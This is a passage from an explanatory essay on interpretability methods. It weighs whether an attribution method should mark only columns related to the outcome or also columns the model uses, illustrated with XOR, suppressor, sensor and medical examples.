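Wilming and colleagues argue that a method should count a column as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. This definition excludes suppressors, but also both columns of an XOR rule, since neither is related to the outcome by itself. They acknowledge that nonlinear tasks may need a different definition.

The correct answers for Clark and colleagues' XOR task do not agree with this definition, although the researchers write that they do. Each shape is equally likely to be positive or negative in both classes, so no single pixel of it is related to the class. The shapes count as important only because the researchers know how they made the images. The same is true of PatternLocal's example, where none of the three columns is related to the outcome on its own.

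Deciding whether a column is signal or noise can require knowing how the data were generated. In the table with two independent coin flips, the outcome is 1 if the flips differ. A tester can produce an identical table by flipping one coin for the outcome and another for noise. Column 1 then records whether the two coins differ, and column 2 records the noise. Column 2 is half of the rule under the first procedure and background noise that hides the outcome under the second. Both procedures produce the four possible rows equally often, so no method can tell from the table, or from a model trained on it, which one was used.

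A different causal system can also produce the numbers in the sensor table. Suppose each unit of a drug raises a hormone by 2, each unit of the hormone raises the outcome by 1, and each unit of the drug directly lowers the outcome by 2. The hormone takes the place of the machine sensor, and the drug takes the place of the track sensor. But the drug has two real effects on the outcome that cancel out, as in Pearl's example of the birth-control pill. Such cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence in most systems, and Wilming and colleagues consider it largely irrelevant in practice, but some systems produce it by design. A good thermostat, for instance, keeps the indoor temperature almost unrelated to the temperature outside.

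### Which answer suits which purpose

The case for marking only related columns is based on how people read explanations. If a method highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a disease, doctors will probably assume the region is involved in the disease. Researchers looking for biomarkers could waste years on a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues give the more drastic example of a surgeon deciding where to cut without damaging a brain function. Large weights in the wrong place could lead the surgeon to remove the wrong tissue.

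The opposing view is that an explanation should show what the model uses. If the track sensor fails and reads zero, the exact predictor's average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting the average. An engineer would not expect this after seeing an explanation that gave the sensor a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a column's influence on the model can be useful for debugging. That influence also matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a medical model uses patients' sex, regardless of how sex relates to the disease.

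Even within medicine, whether such a column matters can depend on the purpose. A researcher asking what the disease does to the body should ignore the patient's sex in the blood-marker example, but a company that turns the marker into a diagnostic test has to include it. Haufe and colleagues similarly contrast the surgeon with a brain-computer interface for paralysed patients, which needs accurate predictions more than interpretable weights.

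Wilming and colleagues suggest marking only columns that are both related to the outcome and important to the model. That would suit the biomarker researcher but would hide the track sensor from the engineer. Reporting a separate score for each property avoids this. The table adds to the sensor example an independent noise column and an exact copy of the machine sensor, and the model ignores the copy.

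| Column | Coefficient on a common scale | Covariance with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| machine sensor | 1.41 | 1 |
| track sensor | −1.00 | 0 |
| unused copy of the machine sensor | 0 | 1 |
| independent noise | 0 | 0 |

The engineer can use the coefficients to decide which sensors to maintain, and the researcher can use the covariances to find which ones pick up the machine's vibration. The independent noise column is irrelevant by both scores, but the scores differ on the track sensor and the unused copy.
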